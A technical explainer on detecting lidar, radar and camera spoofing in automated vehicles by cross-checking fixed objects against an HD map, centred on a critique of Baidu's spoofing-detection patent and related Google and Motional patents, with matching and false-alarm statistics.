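# Detecting sensor spoofing in automated vehicles by cross-checking static objects between camera, lidar, radar and map

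## How cameras, lidar, radar and maps describe fixed objects

Automated vehicles observe the road mainly with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar (which measures it with radio waves). Many also carry a high-definition (HD) map, which stores lanes, signs, poles and other fixed features of the road to an accuracy of centimetres. Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals so that its output is wrong. It can make the sensor detect an object that does not exist (a false object), and the vehicle may then brake hard on an empty road. It can also make the sensor miss a real object (a hidden object), which the vehicle may then hit.

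A cross-check compares data about the same place from different sensors, or from a sensor and the map. It can reveal an attack because deceiving one sensor does not automatically deceive the others. The Chinese technology company Baidu has patented a version that uses fixed objects.

In this example, a vehicle is driving north along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A speed-limit sign stands 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the vehicle's path, and the HD map records it. A car parked on the far side of the street, 25 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left, is not on the map. Someone at the roadside aims a laser at the vehicle's lidar, which then reports a car-sized object 20 metres ahead in the lane, although the lane is empty.

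### What each sensor measures

Each pixel in a camera image records the colour and brightness of light arriving along one line of sight, so the image shows an object's direction precisely and captures any print on it. The camera does not measure distance, so a small sign nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Software has to estimate the distance using a second camera, the object's known size or the point where its base meets the ground. A neural network usually turns the image into a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception.

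A lidar emits infrared pulses and times their echoes. The light covers the distance twice, so the distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo from the sign comes back after about 267 nanoseconds. Thousands of measurements in different directions make up a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points that traces the surfaces around the vehicle. The point cloud gives distance, shape and the strength of each echo, but no colour or print. The attack in the street works because the lidar applies the same formula to any matching pulse. If one reaches the receiver 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar computes a distance of 20 metres, even if an attacker sent the pulse.

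Automotive radar typically emits chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies, f, grows with the distance to the object. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation as f = 2SR/c, where S is the rate at which the frequency rises, R is the distance and c is the speed of light. The radar can separate two objects if their distances differ by at least c/(2B), where B is the width of the frequency band that a chirp covers; a band of 1 gigahertz gives 15 centimetres. If the distance is changing, the phase of the echo shifts from chirp to chirp, and the radar calculates the speed of approach from this shift. It measures direction from phase differences between neighbouring antennas. Angular resolution depends mainly on the width of the antenna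 array, so a radar small enough to fit behind a bumper measures direction poorly. An uncertainty of two degrees amounts to 1.4 metres at the distance of the sign.

Newer "4D" radars also measure elevation, but their returns are still sparse and uneven, and their point clouds are less complete than those of lidar, according to a review by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*. They also note that radar measures speed only along the line of sight, so information about sideways motion has to come from another source.

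According to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), darkness and glare impair cameras, heavy rain and fog can impair lidar, and radar works well in rain, fog and snow but has lower resolution. A radar return with no matching camera detection is therefore not unusual in fog.

### Signs, poles and barriers

A road sign is the easiest of the common fixed objects to compare. The camera can read the digits on it. The lidar detects a flat plate and measures its distance. Signs also reflect light strongly, so software can find them in the point cloud by the strength of the echo alone, which *Pole-based Vehicle Localization with Vector Maps* (2024) mentions as an easy method. Radar may detect the metal but cannot read the digits.

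Poles are harder to detect because they are thin. If a lidar's beams lie 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points at 40 metres are 14 centimetres apart, and a pole 8 centimetres across may receive a single column of points or none. Cameras miss poles too. Missaoui, Noizet and Xu (2024), in *Map-aided annotation for pole base detection*, trained a standard object detector to find the point where a pole, sign or traffic light meets the ground. They tried nine sizes of training box on a public set of driving images. The best found 68% of the labelled bases at the confidence threshold they chose, and about a third of its detections were wrong. Locating the exact base is a stricter target than detecting that a pole is present, but a check that treated each missed pole as a sign of attack would still raise many false alarms.

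A concrete barrier appears to lidar as a long continuous surface, and a camera can usually follow its edges. Radar also detects the barrier, but often reports ghost objects as well. The signal can bounce off the barrier, strike another object and return by a longer path, which produces a detection where nothing stands. Kopp, Kellner and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data*, found that such ghosts are common near guardrails and concrete walls, and most troublesome when they recur at similar places over several measurements. A persistent ghost looks much like a spoofed object, even though there has been no attack.

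*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) uses a standard division of perception errors into state, existence and class errors. A state error is a wrong position or speed. An existence error is a report of an object that is absent or a failure to report one that is present. A class error is a wrong label, such as "vehicle" for a pedestrian. The two results of spoofing defined above are both existence errors. An ordinary fault can also produce either one, so a single such error in a list of objects does not show whether spoofing or a fault caused it.

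Camera, lidar and radar can all, at least in principle, report whether an object exists. The camera is far better at identifying its class, and radar contributes least for fixed objects. Research on recognising objects by radar usually relies on the pattern of speeds in the echo, and *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) points out that this doesn't help with stationary objects. If someone alters the digits on a speed limit sign, lidar and radar will still report a plate on a pole, so only a map that stores the speed limit can contradict the camera.

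### Why radar reports often omit stationary objects

A fixed object approaches a moving car at v cos θ, where v is the car's speed and θ is the angle between the object and the direction of travel. This is 9.97 metres per second for the sign, 9.72 for the parked car, and zero for a wall directly to the side. A radar processor that has an estimate of the car's motion can therefore identify returns from stationary objects, and many processors discard them. Fang and colleagues' method estimates the car's motion from the radar data, predicts the speeds that fixed structures would show, and deliberately suppresses all returns in that range of speeds before it looks for road users. This is sensible for finding moving traffic, but it also removes the sign and the parked car.

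Conventional radar covers only a small vertical angle and measures height poorly, so a bridge or a sign gantry over the road can look like an obstacle on it. Scholtes and Eckstein write that radar is "well capable" of detecting stationary objects, but that driver-assistance systems often neglect these detections to avoid false braking, especially when the object has never been seen to move. They cite recorded drives in which overhead structures set off two of ten automatic braking events in which the driver had not intervened. A plastic container and a metal plate lying on the road caused two further unnecessary brakings.

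As a result, adaptive cruise control in production cars can ignore stationary objects. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page of a Ram owner's manual, says that the system does not react to them, including a stopped vehicle that it never detected in motion. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control on the Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, puts the threshold at 62 mph in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Ford told investigators that it feared sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge abutments.

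A detection by radar alone may carry little weight, as one of the two crashes in the NTSB investigation shows. In March 2024 a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in Philadelphia struck a stopped car, and two people died. The Mach-E's combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact. The camera registered no threat, so the investigators concluded that the detection most likely came from radar, and the system did not treat it as certain enough for emergency braking. The Mach-E is a driver-assistance car, and driverless vehicles may well process radar differently.

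Radar misses fixed objects largely because its processing filters out stationary detections. *Landmark-based Vehicle Self-Localization Using Automotive Polarimetric Radars* (2024) describes a system that positions a vehicle from fixed landmarks in radar data, and its radar map contained fence posts that a commercial HD map lacked. A cross-check on fixed objects therefore needs the radar's detections from before this filtering. If only the filtered list is available, the lack of a radar detection at 20 metres is no evidence that an object there is false, because a real parked car would be missing too.

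### What the map stores and how the vehicle finds its place on it

*High-Definition Map Generation Technologies For Autonomous Driving* (2022) traces the HD map to research at Mercedes-Benz in 2010. There is still no single standard for its structure, but most versions consist of layers. The mapping company HERE, for example, has separate models for the road network, the lanes, and a "localization model" of guardrails, walls, signs and pole-like objects (*The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry*, 2019). *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes a scheme with an added layer for things that change within hours, such as roadworks, lane closures and broken-down vehicles, and some other schemes have one too. Such objects matter to a cross-check because they are real and stationary but missing from an ordinary map.

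Missaoui and colleagues distinguish two kinds of map. The first stores low-level measurements such as a point cloud. It takes little human labour to build, but it needs a lot of storage and may work only with sensors similar to those used to make it. The second, the vector map, stores each sign or pole as a labelled point or line. It is compact and works with any sensor, but it takes more human labour to build and can be harder to update automatically. The vector map is better suited to object-by-object comparison because it already lists individual objects.

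Localisation is the vehicle's estimate of its own position and heading on the map. The vehicle commonly starts with satellite positioning and an inertial unit, which tracks acceleration and rotation, then improves the estimate by matching sensor data to the map. An early system described in *Implementing a Cloud Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2017) compared each new lidar scan with a grid that stored the ground's height and reflectivity in cells about 5 centimetres across. With a vector map, the vehicle can instead recognise a roadside object and calculate its own position from the object's mapped position.

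The accuracy is good, though better across the road than along it. *LiDAR-based HD Map Localization using Semantic Generalized ICP with Road Marking Detection* (2024) reports sideways errors of centimetres and lengthwise errors below 0.20 metres over eight test drives. The radar system mentioned above was also less accurate along the road. Lane boundaries fixed the vehicle's sideways position, but there were few landmarks to fix its lengthwise position, so lengthwise errors built up. Association errors are worse than either, because a vehicle that matches a detected pole to the wrong pole on the map can badly misjudge its position.

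The roadside attacker has not altered the map, but to use it the vehicle needs an estimate of its own position, which it computes partly from its sensors. If an attack shifts that estimate, the expected position of every mapped object relative to the vehicle shifts too.

### From a map position to a place in each sensor's data

Suppose the vehicle's position on the map is (x, y) and its heading is θ, measured anticlockwise from east. Missaoui and colleagues convert a mapped object at (X, Y) into the vehicle's own frame with a shift and a rotation:

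forward = cos θ · (X − x) + sin θ · (Y − y)

left = −sin θ · (X − x) + cos θ · (Y − y)

If the vehicle is at (100, 200) and heading north, so that θ is 90 degrees, a sign at (103, 240) is 40 metres forward and −3 metres left, meaning 3 metres to the right. An error in the heading shifts an object's expected position more the further away the object is. An error of one degree shifts the sign's expected position by 0.7 metres, but shifts an object 10 metres away by only 0.17 metres.

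The last step differs for each sensor. It converts the pole's position into what that sensor should measure, and corrects for where the sensor is mounted on the vehicle. Without that correction, the lidar should return points about 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. The radar should detect the pole at 40.1 metres, 4.3 degrees to the right, closing at 9.97 metres per second. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pole should appear 75 pixels to the right of the image centre (1,000 × 3/40 = 75).

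An object's vertical position in the image is harder to determine. The map that Missaoui and colleagues used had no heights, so they placed every object at ground level, which misplaced the projected points in the image where the ground was uneven. They corrected this by using the height of the nearest lidar point on the ground. They also removed objects hidden from the camera by something such as a bus. They treated an object as hidden if the lidar points around its expected place in the image were clearly nearer than the object itself. Some errors remained, including a slight misalignment between the lidar and camera under the manufacturer's calibration.

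The procedure was designed to label training images, but a cross-check against the map needs the same geometry. An attacker could exploit the occlusion step because it relies on the lidar. In the street, the line from the vehicle to the sign passes 1.5 metres to the right of the lane's centre at a distance of 20 metres. A false object a metre further to the right would lie across that line, and the procedure would then attribute the sign's absence from the camera image to ordinary occlusion.

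With all four sources in hand, and radar detections taken before filtering, the street looks like this in clear weather:

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar | HD map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped sign, 40 m ahead, 3 m right | Speed-limit sign | Flat, reflective plate on a pole | Stationary return | Sign |
| Parked car, 25 m ahead, 6 m left | Car | Car-shaped cluster of points | Stationary return | No entry |
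| False object, 20 m ahead in the lane | Empty road | Car-sized cluster of points | No return | No entry |

The camera and radar, not the map, separate the parked car from the false object, since the map lists neither. The map does list the sign, so if an attack made the lidar miss the sign, the map would show that something should be there.

### Where separate reports survive

The comparison in the table requires a separate report from each sensor, which not every vehicle produces. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. In early fusion, software combines raw data or low-level features, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image, and then runs a single detector on the result. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software compares and merges their lists of detected objects. According to *All You Need for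 Object Detection* (2025), late fusion tolerates the partial failure of a sensor, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of each detector and cannot exploit finer correlations between the sensors' data.

Khan and colleagues give a typical matching rule for late fusion. Software projects the lidar's box into the camera image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the boxes count as one object. The false object in the street would have no matching camera box, and a check could detect the mismatch if it read the lists before the merging step resolved the conflict. An early-fusion detector would output either a car or no car, with no separate camera result to compare with the lidar's.

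Designers have been moving away from late fusion, in which the software detects objects separately for each sensor and the results can be cross-checked. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most recent models combining camera and radar use mid-level fusion, in which the software extracts features from each sensor separately and joins them before detection. Such a vehicle could still run a separate detector for each sensor alongside the fused one, but this would take more computing. Comparing the detectors' object lists would then reveal an attack only if it left the lists inconsistent, and Khan and colleagues identify attacks that deceive several sensors independently as the particular weakness of late fusion.

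## A design document: the Baidu patent on static-object checks

Baidu's cross-check appears in US patent 11,310,269, *Methods to detect spoofing attacks on automated driving systems* (Liu and Qu, 2022). Baidu USA applied for the patent in October 2019 and received it in April 2022. The method tests a vehicle's sensors while it drives, using fixed objects recorded in the HD map, such as road signs and mileage markers.

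An inventor can obtain a patent without building or testing the invention, and Liu and Qu report no experiment. Their patent therefore gives no evidence of how many attacks the check would catch, but it describes the procedure in enough detail for a reader to work through it by hand and see where it goes wrong.

### What the patent covers

Liu and Qu describe a sensor check and a method for detecting attacks on the route. A remote attacker might change the vehicle's destination or send it a long way round. The vehicle loads a list of the mapped objects along its planned route, so a new route changes the list, which prompts the software to examine the route. The software can consider how much longer the new route is, how often the route has changed before and whether the passenger asked for the change.

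The sensor check is a minor part of the US patent. Every independent claim (a claim that stands on its own) concerns malicious re-routing. The sensor check appears only in claims 4, 11 and 18, which depend on those claims and so include all their conditions. Claim 1, for example, requires the system to confirm that a passenger is in the vehicle and to prompt that passenger to request a stop. Claims 4, 11 and 18 would apparently not cover an empty vehicle that ran only the sensor check.

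The check is more prominent in the European application, *Methods and apparatus for detecting spoofing attacks on automated driving systems* (Liu and Qu, 2021), where claim 9 covers it on its own and claims 10 to 14 add refinements. The European Patent Office granted a patent in January 2024 under the title *Computer-implemented method and apparatus for detecting spoofing attacks on automated driving systems* (2024). Claims can change between application and grant, so Baidu may have obtained less than it sought in claim 9.

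### The procedure

The patent's flowchart for the sensor check runs as follows:

1. The vehicle plans its route and loads the mapped objects along it. If the route changes, so does the list.
2. When it reaches a place with a mapped object, it tests whether each sensor can detect and identify that object.
3. If a sensor fails, the vehicle temporarily stops using it. Liu and Qu call this an impaired sensor, whatever the cause.
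4. The vehicle then looks for dynamic objects, which move, and for unmapped objects, which are stationary but not on the map, such as parked cars. It tests whether every sensor can detect and identify those too.
5. It excludes any sensor that fails this second test. If all the sensors pass, it can bring all of them back into use.
6. It checks whether enough sensors remain. If they do, it repeats the procedure until the trip ends. If they don't, it slows down, lets a driver take over if there is one, or stops at the nearest safe place and informs the passenger or the operator.

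Several of these steps leave an engineer with awkward choices, such as how to define "identify." If identifying a sign means knowing what kind of object it is, a working radar will fail at every sign because it gets little more than a stationary return, and the vehicle will keep excluding the radar. The test needs a separate standard for each sensor, and the standard for radar can hardly be more than a return from the right place.

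In the flowchart, the vehicle excludes a sensor first and investigates afterwards. Suppose a van blocks the camera's view of the sign, but the lidar, higher up on the roof, can still detect it. The vehicle would then stop using a working camera. Elsewhere in the patent, Liu and Qu describe a version in which the vehicle waits to exclude a sensor until another sensor has identified the object, or until the doubtful sensor has missed further objects. That version would avoid many needless exclusions, but it would also leave a sensor under attack in use for longer.

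The vehicle may readmit a sensor too easily. If an attack hides objects from the lidar only in the direction of the sign, the lidar misses the sign and the vehicle excludes the lidar. Moments later the camera, radar and lidar all detect the parked car on the other side of the street, and the vehicle can readmit the lidar while the attack continues.

The European claims also differ on how many failures indicate an impaired sensor. Under claim 9, a sensor counts as impaired if it cannot identify the mapped object *or* the dynamic object. Claim 10 describes a sensor that fails on the mapped object and then, as confirmation, on the dynamic object. Suppose a healthy camera misses one sign in ten and one car in ten, and the misses are independent. Requiring either failure would wrongly flag the camera 19% of the time, while requiring both would wrongly flag it 1% of the time.

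Mapped objects are also too far apart for the check to rely on them alone. If signs stand 200 metres apart, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second passes one every 20 seconds, but it would reach a false object 20 metres ahead in two seconds. Between signs, the check depends entirely on the second test, where the map does not help.

For the last step, Liu and Qu suggest counting the remaining sensors and comparing the count with a minimum. The count doesn't distinguish between types of sensor, so a vehicle with six cameras, a lidar and a radar could lose the lidar and the radar and still have six sensors, all of which darkness would impair.

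### Attack or surroundings?

A sensor can miss an object because of fog, glare or a passing lorry, so the check needs a way to separate these causes from spoofing. Under Liu and Qu's rule, the surroundings are the more likely cause if several sensors briefly fail to identify an object. Spoofing becomes more likely if only one sensor fails, either for an extended period or on many objects.

The patent describes spoofing as affecting one sensor, on many objects, for an extended period. This is reasonable, because a lorry can block several sensors at once and then drive off, whereas a laser aimed at the lidar leaves the camera unaffected. But dirt on a camera lens, failed electronics and a knocked mounting also fit the description. An attack can also be too brief to fit it, since a false object that lasts only two seconds can make a vehicle brake hard.

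The rule also leaves out half the cases. It does not cover one sensor failing briefly, perhaps because of glare or a transient fault (a brief wrong reading from a sensor that is neither broken nor attacked). It also does not cover several sensors failing for a long time, as in persistent fog. A consistent multi-sensor attack, which makes two or more sensors report the same untrue thing at the same place and time, could also produce the second pattern by hiding a sign from both the camera and the lidar.

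Liu and Qu's best example compares sensors of the same type. They write that if one of several cameras misses many objects in good visibility, there is a good probability that it is under attack. Because all the cameras face the same weather and light, the comparison is strong evidence that this camera has a problem, though again the problem could be dirt rather than an attack.

The reason a sensor disagrees with the others may not matter much when deciding whether to exclude it. Motional's *Operation-security system for an automated vehicle*, a patent dating back to an August 2016 application, concerns sensors that disagree about an object's location. It acknowledges that an outlying sensor could be damaged, hacked or spoofed, and concludes that the vehicle should probably ignore it in any of these cases. The cause matters more for what the vehicle does next, because stopping is a reasonable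 response to a dirty lens but less obviously so if somebody at the roadside is trying to make the vehicle stop.

In the patent, Liu and Qu do not say how long "brief" is, how many objects are "many", how close to its mapped position an object must appear, or how many sensors are enough. Two engineers could follow the flowchart and build systems that behave very differently, with one excluding sensors constantly and the other almost never.

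### What each disagreement could mean

The procedure treats a sensor's failure to find an object as the sign of trouble. The table lists the possible patterns, innocent and hostile explanations for each, and the result each gives if the flowchart is read literally.

| Object | Which sensors report it | Innocent explanations | Hostile explanations | Result under the flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
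| Mapped | All | The object is there | An attack elsewhere in the scene; several sensors spoofed to show an object that has gone | All sensors stay in use |
| Mapped | Some | Partial occlusion, weather, a thin pole, radar filtering, a faulty sensor | An attack hides the object from the sensors that miss it | Vehicle excludes the sensors that miss it |
| Mapped | None | The object has gone and the map is out of date; a lorry blocks every view; localisation is wrong | A false position, an altered map, a covered or stolen sign, an attack on every sensor | Vehicle excludes every sensor and stops |
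| Unmapped | All | A parked car, a traffic cone, a new sign | A consistent multi-sensor attack; a real obstacle that someone has put there | All sensors stay in use |
| Unmapped | Some | A real object that the other sensors miss; a radar ghost | A false object in the sensors that report it, or a real object hidden from those that don't | Vehicle excludes the sensors that do not report it |
| Unmapped | None | An empty road | A real object hidden from every sensor | No test takes place |

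Suppose a council removes a sign. Read literally, the patent would have every vehicle with the old map exclude all its sensors and stop, because none of them would find the mapped object. Liu and Qu surely do not intend this. One passage describes excluding a sensor that misses the object when the others find it, which would avoid the problem, but the flowchart omits that condition. When every sensor misses the same mapped object, the map or the vehicle's estimated position is more likely to be wrong than the sensors. It therefore matters how often maps go out of date, which fleet data can help to estimate.

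In the patent's section on re-routing, the vehicle may also confirm that its route has changed by finding that it can no longer identify an object from the old route. A missing sign can therefore be evidence of either a new route or an impaired sensor, and an engineer who built both methods would have to decide which test runs first.

The hardest case in the table is an unmapped object that only some sensors report. Either the sensors that report it or the sensors that miss it are wrong, and the pattern of reports alone does not show which. The flowchart always treats the sensors that miss it as wrong.

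### A false object in the lidar alone

The attack in the street is an example of this. Liu and Qu note in their introduction that spoofing can trick a sensor into providing false information. Yet their procedure only tests whether a sensor has missed something, not whether it has reported something that isn't there.

Suppose the engineer has set a sensible standard for radar, so that all three sensors pass the test on the speed-limit sign. The false object does not block the lidar's view of the sign. The vehicle then looks for dynamic and unmapped objects. All three sensors detect the parked car, but only the lidar reports the false object. Under the flowchart, the vehicle can therefore exclude the camera and the radar and keep the lidar.

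This is an inference from the text, since Liu and Qu do not work through an example with a false object. If it is right, the check removes the two sensors that are working correctly and keeps the one under attack. The outcome then depends on the minimum number of sensors. If one is enough, the vehicle drives on with the lidar alone and brakes for a car that does not exist. It also can no longer detect when the attacker hides a real object from the lidar. If one is not enough, the vehicle slows down or stops, which may have been the attacker's only goal.

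The rule for telling an attack from the effect of the surroundings also gives the wrong answer. Two sensors have failed at the same time, so if the attack is short, the rule attributes the failures to the surroundings. The result is worse if the vehicle has already excluded the radar for failing to identify the sign. The camera is then the only sensor still in use that fails to find the object, and if the attack continues, the rule indicates that the camera is being spoofed.

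There are two more favourable readings. The vehicle might run the second test only on objects that sensor fusion has already confirmed. If fusion required two sensors to agree, it would discard the false object before the test and the camera and radar would stay in use, but the attack would go unreported. The other reading relies on claim 11 of the European application, which treats a sensor as impaired when it is the *only* one that cannot identify the object. The camera and radar both miss the false object, so neither would meet that condition, but on a vehicle with just a camera and a lidar, the camera would.

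The underlying mistake is to use the same logic for mapped and unmapped objects. The map provides evidence of an object independently of the sensors under test, so it is fair to suspect a sensor that fails to detect a mapped object. But the only evidence for an unmapped object is a sensor's report, which may be false.

### A possible repair

The smallest change that would fix this is to count a report of an unmapped or dynamic object against another sensor only if at least two sensors of different types report the object. If only one sensor reports it, and the others have a clear view of the place and detect nothing there, the disagreement should count against that one sensor.

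In the street, the false object would then correctly count against the lidar, because the camera and radar both have a clear view of an empty lane. If an attack instead hid the parked car from the lidar, the camera and radar would both report the car, and the mismatch would again correctly count against the lidar.

The words "clear view" matter because in thick fog a radar may be the only sensor to detect a stopped car, and a simple majority vote would reject its correct report. The check would have to determine that the camera and lidar could not have detected the car, and return no verdict. It should also avoid using the suspect sensor to decide what the others can detect, and it would need the radar's unfiltered detections.

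Doubt about a report is also a poor reason to ignore the object. The Mach-E that crashed in Philadelphia did not brake for a detection of this kind, and the stopped car was real. A repaired check could mark the lidar as doubtful while the vehicle still slowed for the object, at least until the camera had a closer view. The attacker would still cause some delay, but not hard braking or the loss of two good sensors.

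Motional's method already checks for an outlier among three sensors. It averages the locations that the camera, lidar and radar give for an object, and ignores a sensor whose location differs from the average by more than a threshold, such as half a metre. Suppose the camera places a car 25.2 metres away, the lidar 25.0 and a spoofed radar 28.0. The average is 26.07 metres, and all three sensors differ from it by more than half a metre because the false value has raised the average. The method then ignores only the sensor furthest from the average, here the radar, and recalculates the average as 25.1 metres.

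A limit of half a metre may be too strict for radar. If a working radar's measurement of the parked car's direction is off by two degrees, it places the car about 0.9 metres to one side. Even if the camera and lidar are exactly right, the radar's location for the car is then about 0.6 metres from the average, and the vehicle ignores it. More fundamentally, the method compares locations, and a sensor that detects nothing gives no location. To deal with the false object in the street, the method would have to treat an empty lane as a report.

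Motional also describes a check over time, in which the controller predicts where an object should be a fifth of a second later and rejects a reading that lies too far from the prediction. This could expose a false object that jumps about. But if the attacker keeps the delay of the pulses constant, the false object stays 20 metres ahead, like a car driving at the same speed. It could then pass the check, because the prediction allows for an object's own motion.

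### Google's earlier patent

Google patented a way for sensors to check one another several years before Baidu's application. *Cross-validating sensors of an autonomous vehicle* (Zhu, Dolgov and Urmson, 2015; US patent 9,221,396, filed September 2012) deals with failing and inaccurate sensors and does not discuss attacks.

The fullest account is in a continuation patent with the same title by Zhu, Dolgov and Urmson (2017). The vehicle uses one sensor as a reference to evaluate another, for example a camera to check a lidar. It picks out objects that should be in both sensors' fields of view, mainly other vehicles, and compares the two sensors' measurements of their position, speed, heading and size. It can also compare the boxes that software draws around each object. If the lidar's boxes are consistently too far to the left, the lidar may need recalibration.

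Unlike Liu and Qu, Zhu and colleagues give example thresholds of one metre for position and 0.5 km/h for speed. Their design also escalates its responses more gradually. A difference that exceeds one threshold is logged, one that exceeds two triggers an error message, and one that exceeds three triggers a request for the passenger to take control. A separate counter records failures over time and triggers an error message at 50 and a request to take over at 200.

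This suits a sensor that is slowly going out of alignment, but it is too slow for an attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest intervals such as one check every 10 metres. At 10 metres per second, if each check added one failure, the counter would take 50 seconds to reach the first warning, but the vehicle would reach the false object in two seconds. Part of the gradual approach might still be useful, since a vehicle that logs a first disagreement and acts only on a later one would not lose the use of its camera because of a single van.

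Google's method would probably not exclude the working camera in the street, but only because it would not examine the false object. Claim 1 of *Cross-validating sensors of an autonomous vehicle* requires the system to calculate a difference when a vehicle is present in the data from both sensors. The false object is present only in the lidar data, so there is nothing to compare. The patent's description is broader than the claim and includes testing whether the second sensor detects the object. The result of that test depends on which sensor is the reference. If it is the lidar, the camera would fail for not detecting a car that isn't there, which is the same error as in Baidu's flowchart.

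### Removing mapped objects from live perception

A later Baidu patent, *Static obstacle map based perception system* (2023, US patent 11,556,127), takes nearly the opposite approach. Its vehicle uses mapped objects instead of detecting them while driving. A mapping vehicle first drives the route several times, perhaps five to ten. Software combines the lidar data, detects the objects and discards everything that moves or could move, including parked cars and traffic cones. It keeps fixed objects such as guardrails, signs and trees within about 5 metres of the road's edge, and records their positions and shapes.

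When a vehicle later drives the route, it removes these objects from the area that its perception software searches. Once the software has searched for everything else, the vehicle adds the recorded objects to the result, for example all those within 200 metres. In the patent's example, another vehicle partly blocks a guardrail from view. The map already contains the guardrail, so the software can concentrate on detecting the other vehicle.

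This gives some protection against spoofing, although the patent does not present it as a defence. If an attack hides a mapped guardrail from the lidar, the guardrail still appears in the final result because it comes from the map. The attack has no effect, but it also goes undetected. The method does not help with the false object in the street, because that object is in the lane, inside the area the software searches.

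However, the final result can't be used to cross-check mapped objects, because it includes them whether or not any sensor detected them. The speed-limit sign would still appear after a lorry had knocked it down, so comparing the result with the map would only compare the map with itself. A vehicle could use both Baidu methods, but the sensor check would need each sensor's data from before the software removed the mapped objects.

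Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes a related filter in Baidu's own driving software. The filter removes lidar points outside the HD map's drivable area (road surfaces and junctions), including those from roadside signs, before the software looks for obstacles. On a vehicle with this filter, the signs would always be missing from the lidar's obstacle list, so a check that used this list would exclude a lidar that had detected them correctly.

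## Theory: how much disagreement justifies an alarm

Baidu's patent does not specify how far a detection may lie from an object's mapped position or how many missed objects should count against a sensor. An engineer can calculate both from the sensors' ordinary error rates, but only with assumptions about those errors that traffic, weather or a careful attacker can make false.

### When two reports count as the same object

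Suppose the map places a speed-limit sign 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, and the radar detects a stationary return at the expected distance but 2 metres too far left. This may well be the sign, because the radar's sideways error at that distance is about 1.4 metres. A return in the expected direction but 2 metres too far away would probably come from something else, since radar measures distance much more precisely than sideways position.

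The usual test therefore scales each gap by its uncertainty. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

m² = (z − z̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − z̄)

where z is the measured position, z̄ is the expected position, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how large the gap tends to be in each direction. When forward and sideways errors are unrelated, the formula reduces to

m² = (forward gap)² / (forward variance) + (sideways gap)² / (sideways variance)

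If both positions belong to the same object and the errors follow a normal distribution, m² follows a chi-square distribution. For two-dimensional measurements, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a threshold of about 9.21, and 99% of true matches fall below it.

Suppose the radar's typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.2 metres in distance and 1.4 metres sideways, and the vehicle's own position is uncertain by 0.2 metres forward and 0.1 metres sideways. Variances add, so the total variance is 0.08 forward and 1.97 sideways. The return 2 metres to the left has an m² of 2.03 and matches the sign, while the return 2 metres too far away has an m² of 50 and does not. A fixed limit of half a metre, as in Motional's patent, would reject both.

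With these figures, however, the scaled test accepts a radar return up to 4.3 metres to one side of the sign, which is more than the width of a typical lane. A parked van at the right distance or a spoofed return could be mistaken for the sign, so a radar match is only weak evidence that the sign is there. The test also rejects 1% of true matches, so even a perfect detector would have about a 10% chance of at least one apparent miss over ten signs.

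When the vehicle compares two sensors, error in its map position does not affect the result, because both sensors measure from the vehicle. *ModTrack* (2026), a method for tracking people with several sensors, adds the two sensors' covariance matrices and calculates the probability of a gap at least this large if both had detected the same person. In two dimensions this probability is exp(−m²/2), or 36% for an m² of 2.03. The method then discards every detection that only one sensor supports, because nearly all of these were false positives in its pedestrian data. A spoofing check would have to keep them, since the false car in the street appears only in the lidar data.

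Scaling by uncertainty also makes the test less strict as uncertainty grows. The tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses a larger matching region for an object that has gone a long time without a new measurement. That is sensible for following a racing car, but an attacker who made the vehicle's position estimate less certain would loosen every match against the map.

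Matching by m² can favour an imprecise detection over a precise one that is closer. Along a single axis, a detection 2 metres off with a typical error of 1.4 metres has an m² of about 2, while one only 0.3 metres off with a typical error of 0.1 metres has an m² of 9. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) proposes replacing m² with a distance derived from the likelihood of each match, which also penalises large uncertainty.

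All of this assumes that errors average out to zero. Vibration and heat can make sensors drift out of alignment, according to a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a radar's mounting has turned by three degrees, every return from 40 metres away appears about 2.1 metres to the same side. Each return passes the matching test on its own, and only an average over many objects would expose the fault.

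### Counting misses

Once matching has turned positions into hits and misses, the simplest alarm counts the misses. Suppose a healthy camera misses 5% of the mapped objects in view, each independently of the others. The chance of exactly k misses among ten objects is

C(10, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from ten. Adding up the terms gives the chance of a false alarm in one window of ten objects. If signs stand 200 metres apart and the vehicle drives at 10 metres per second, it passes ten in 200 seconds and completes 18 windows an hour.

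| Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance per window with no attack | False alarms per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 0.21 | 5 hours |
| 4 or more | 0.10% | 0.019 | 54 hours |
| 5 or more | 0.006% | 0.0011 | 870 hours |
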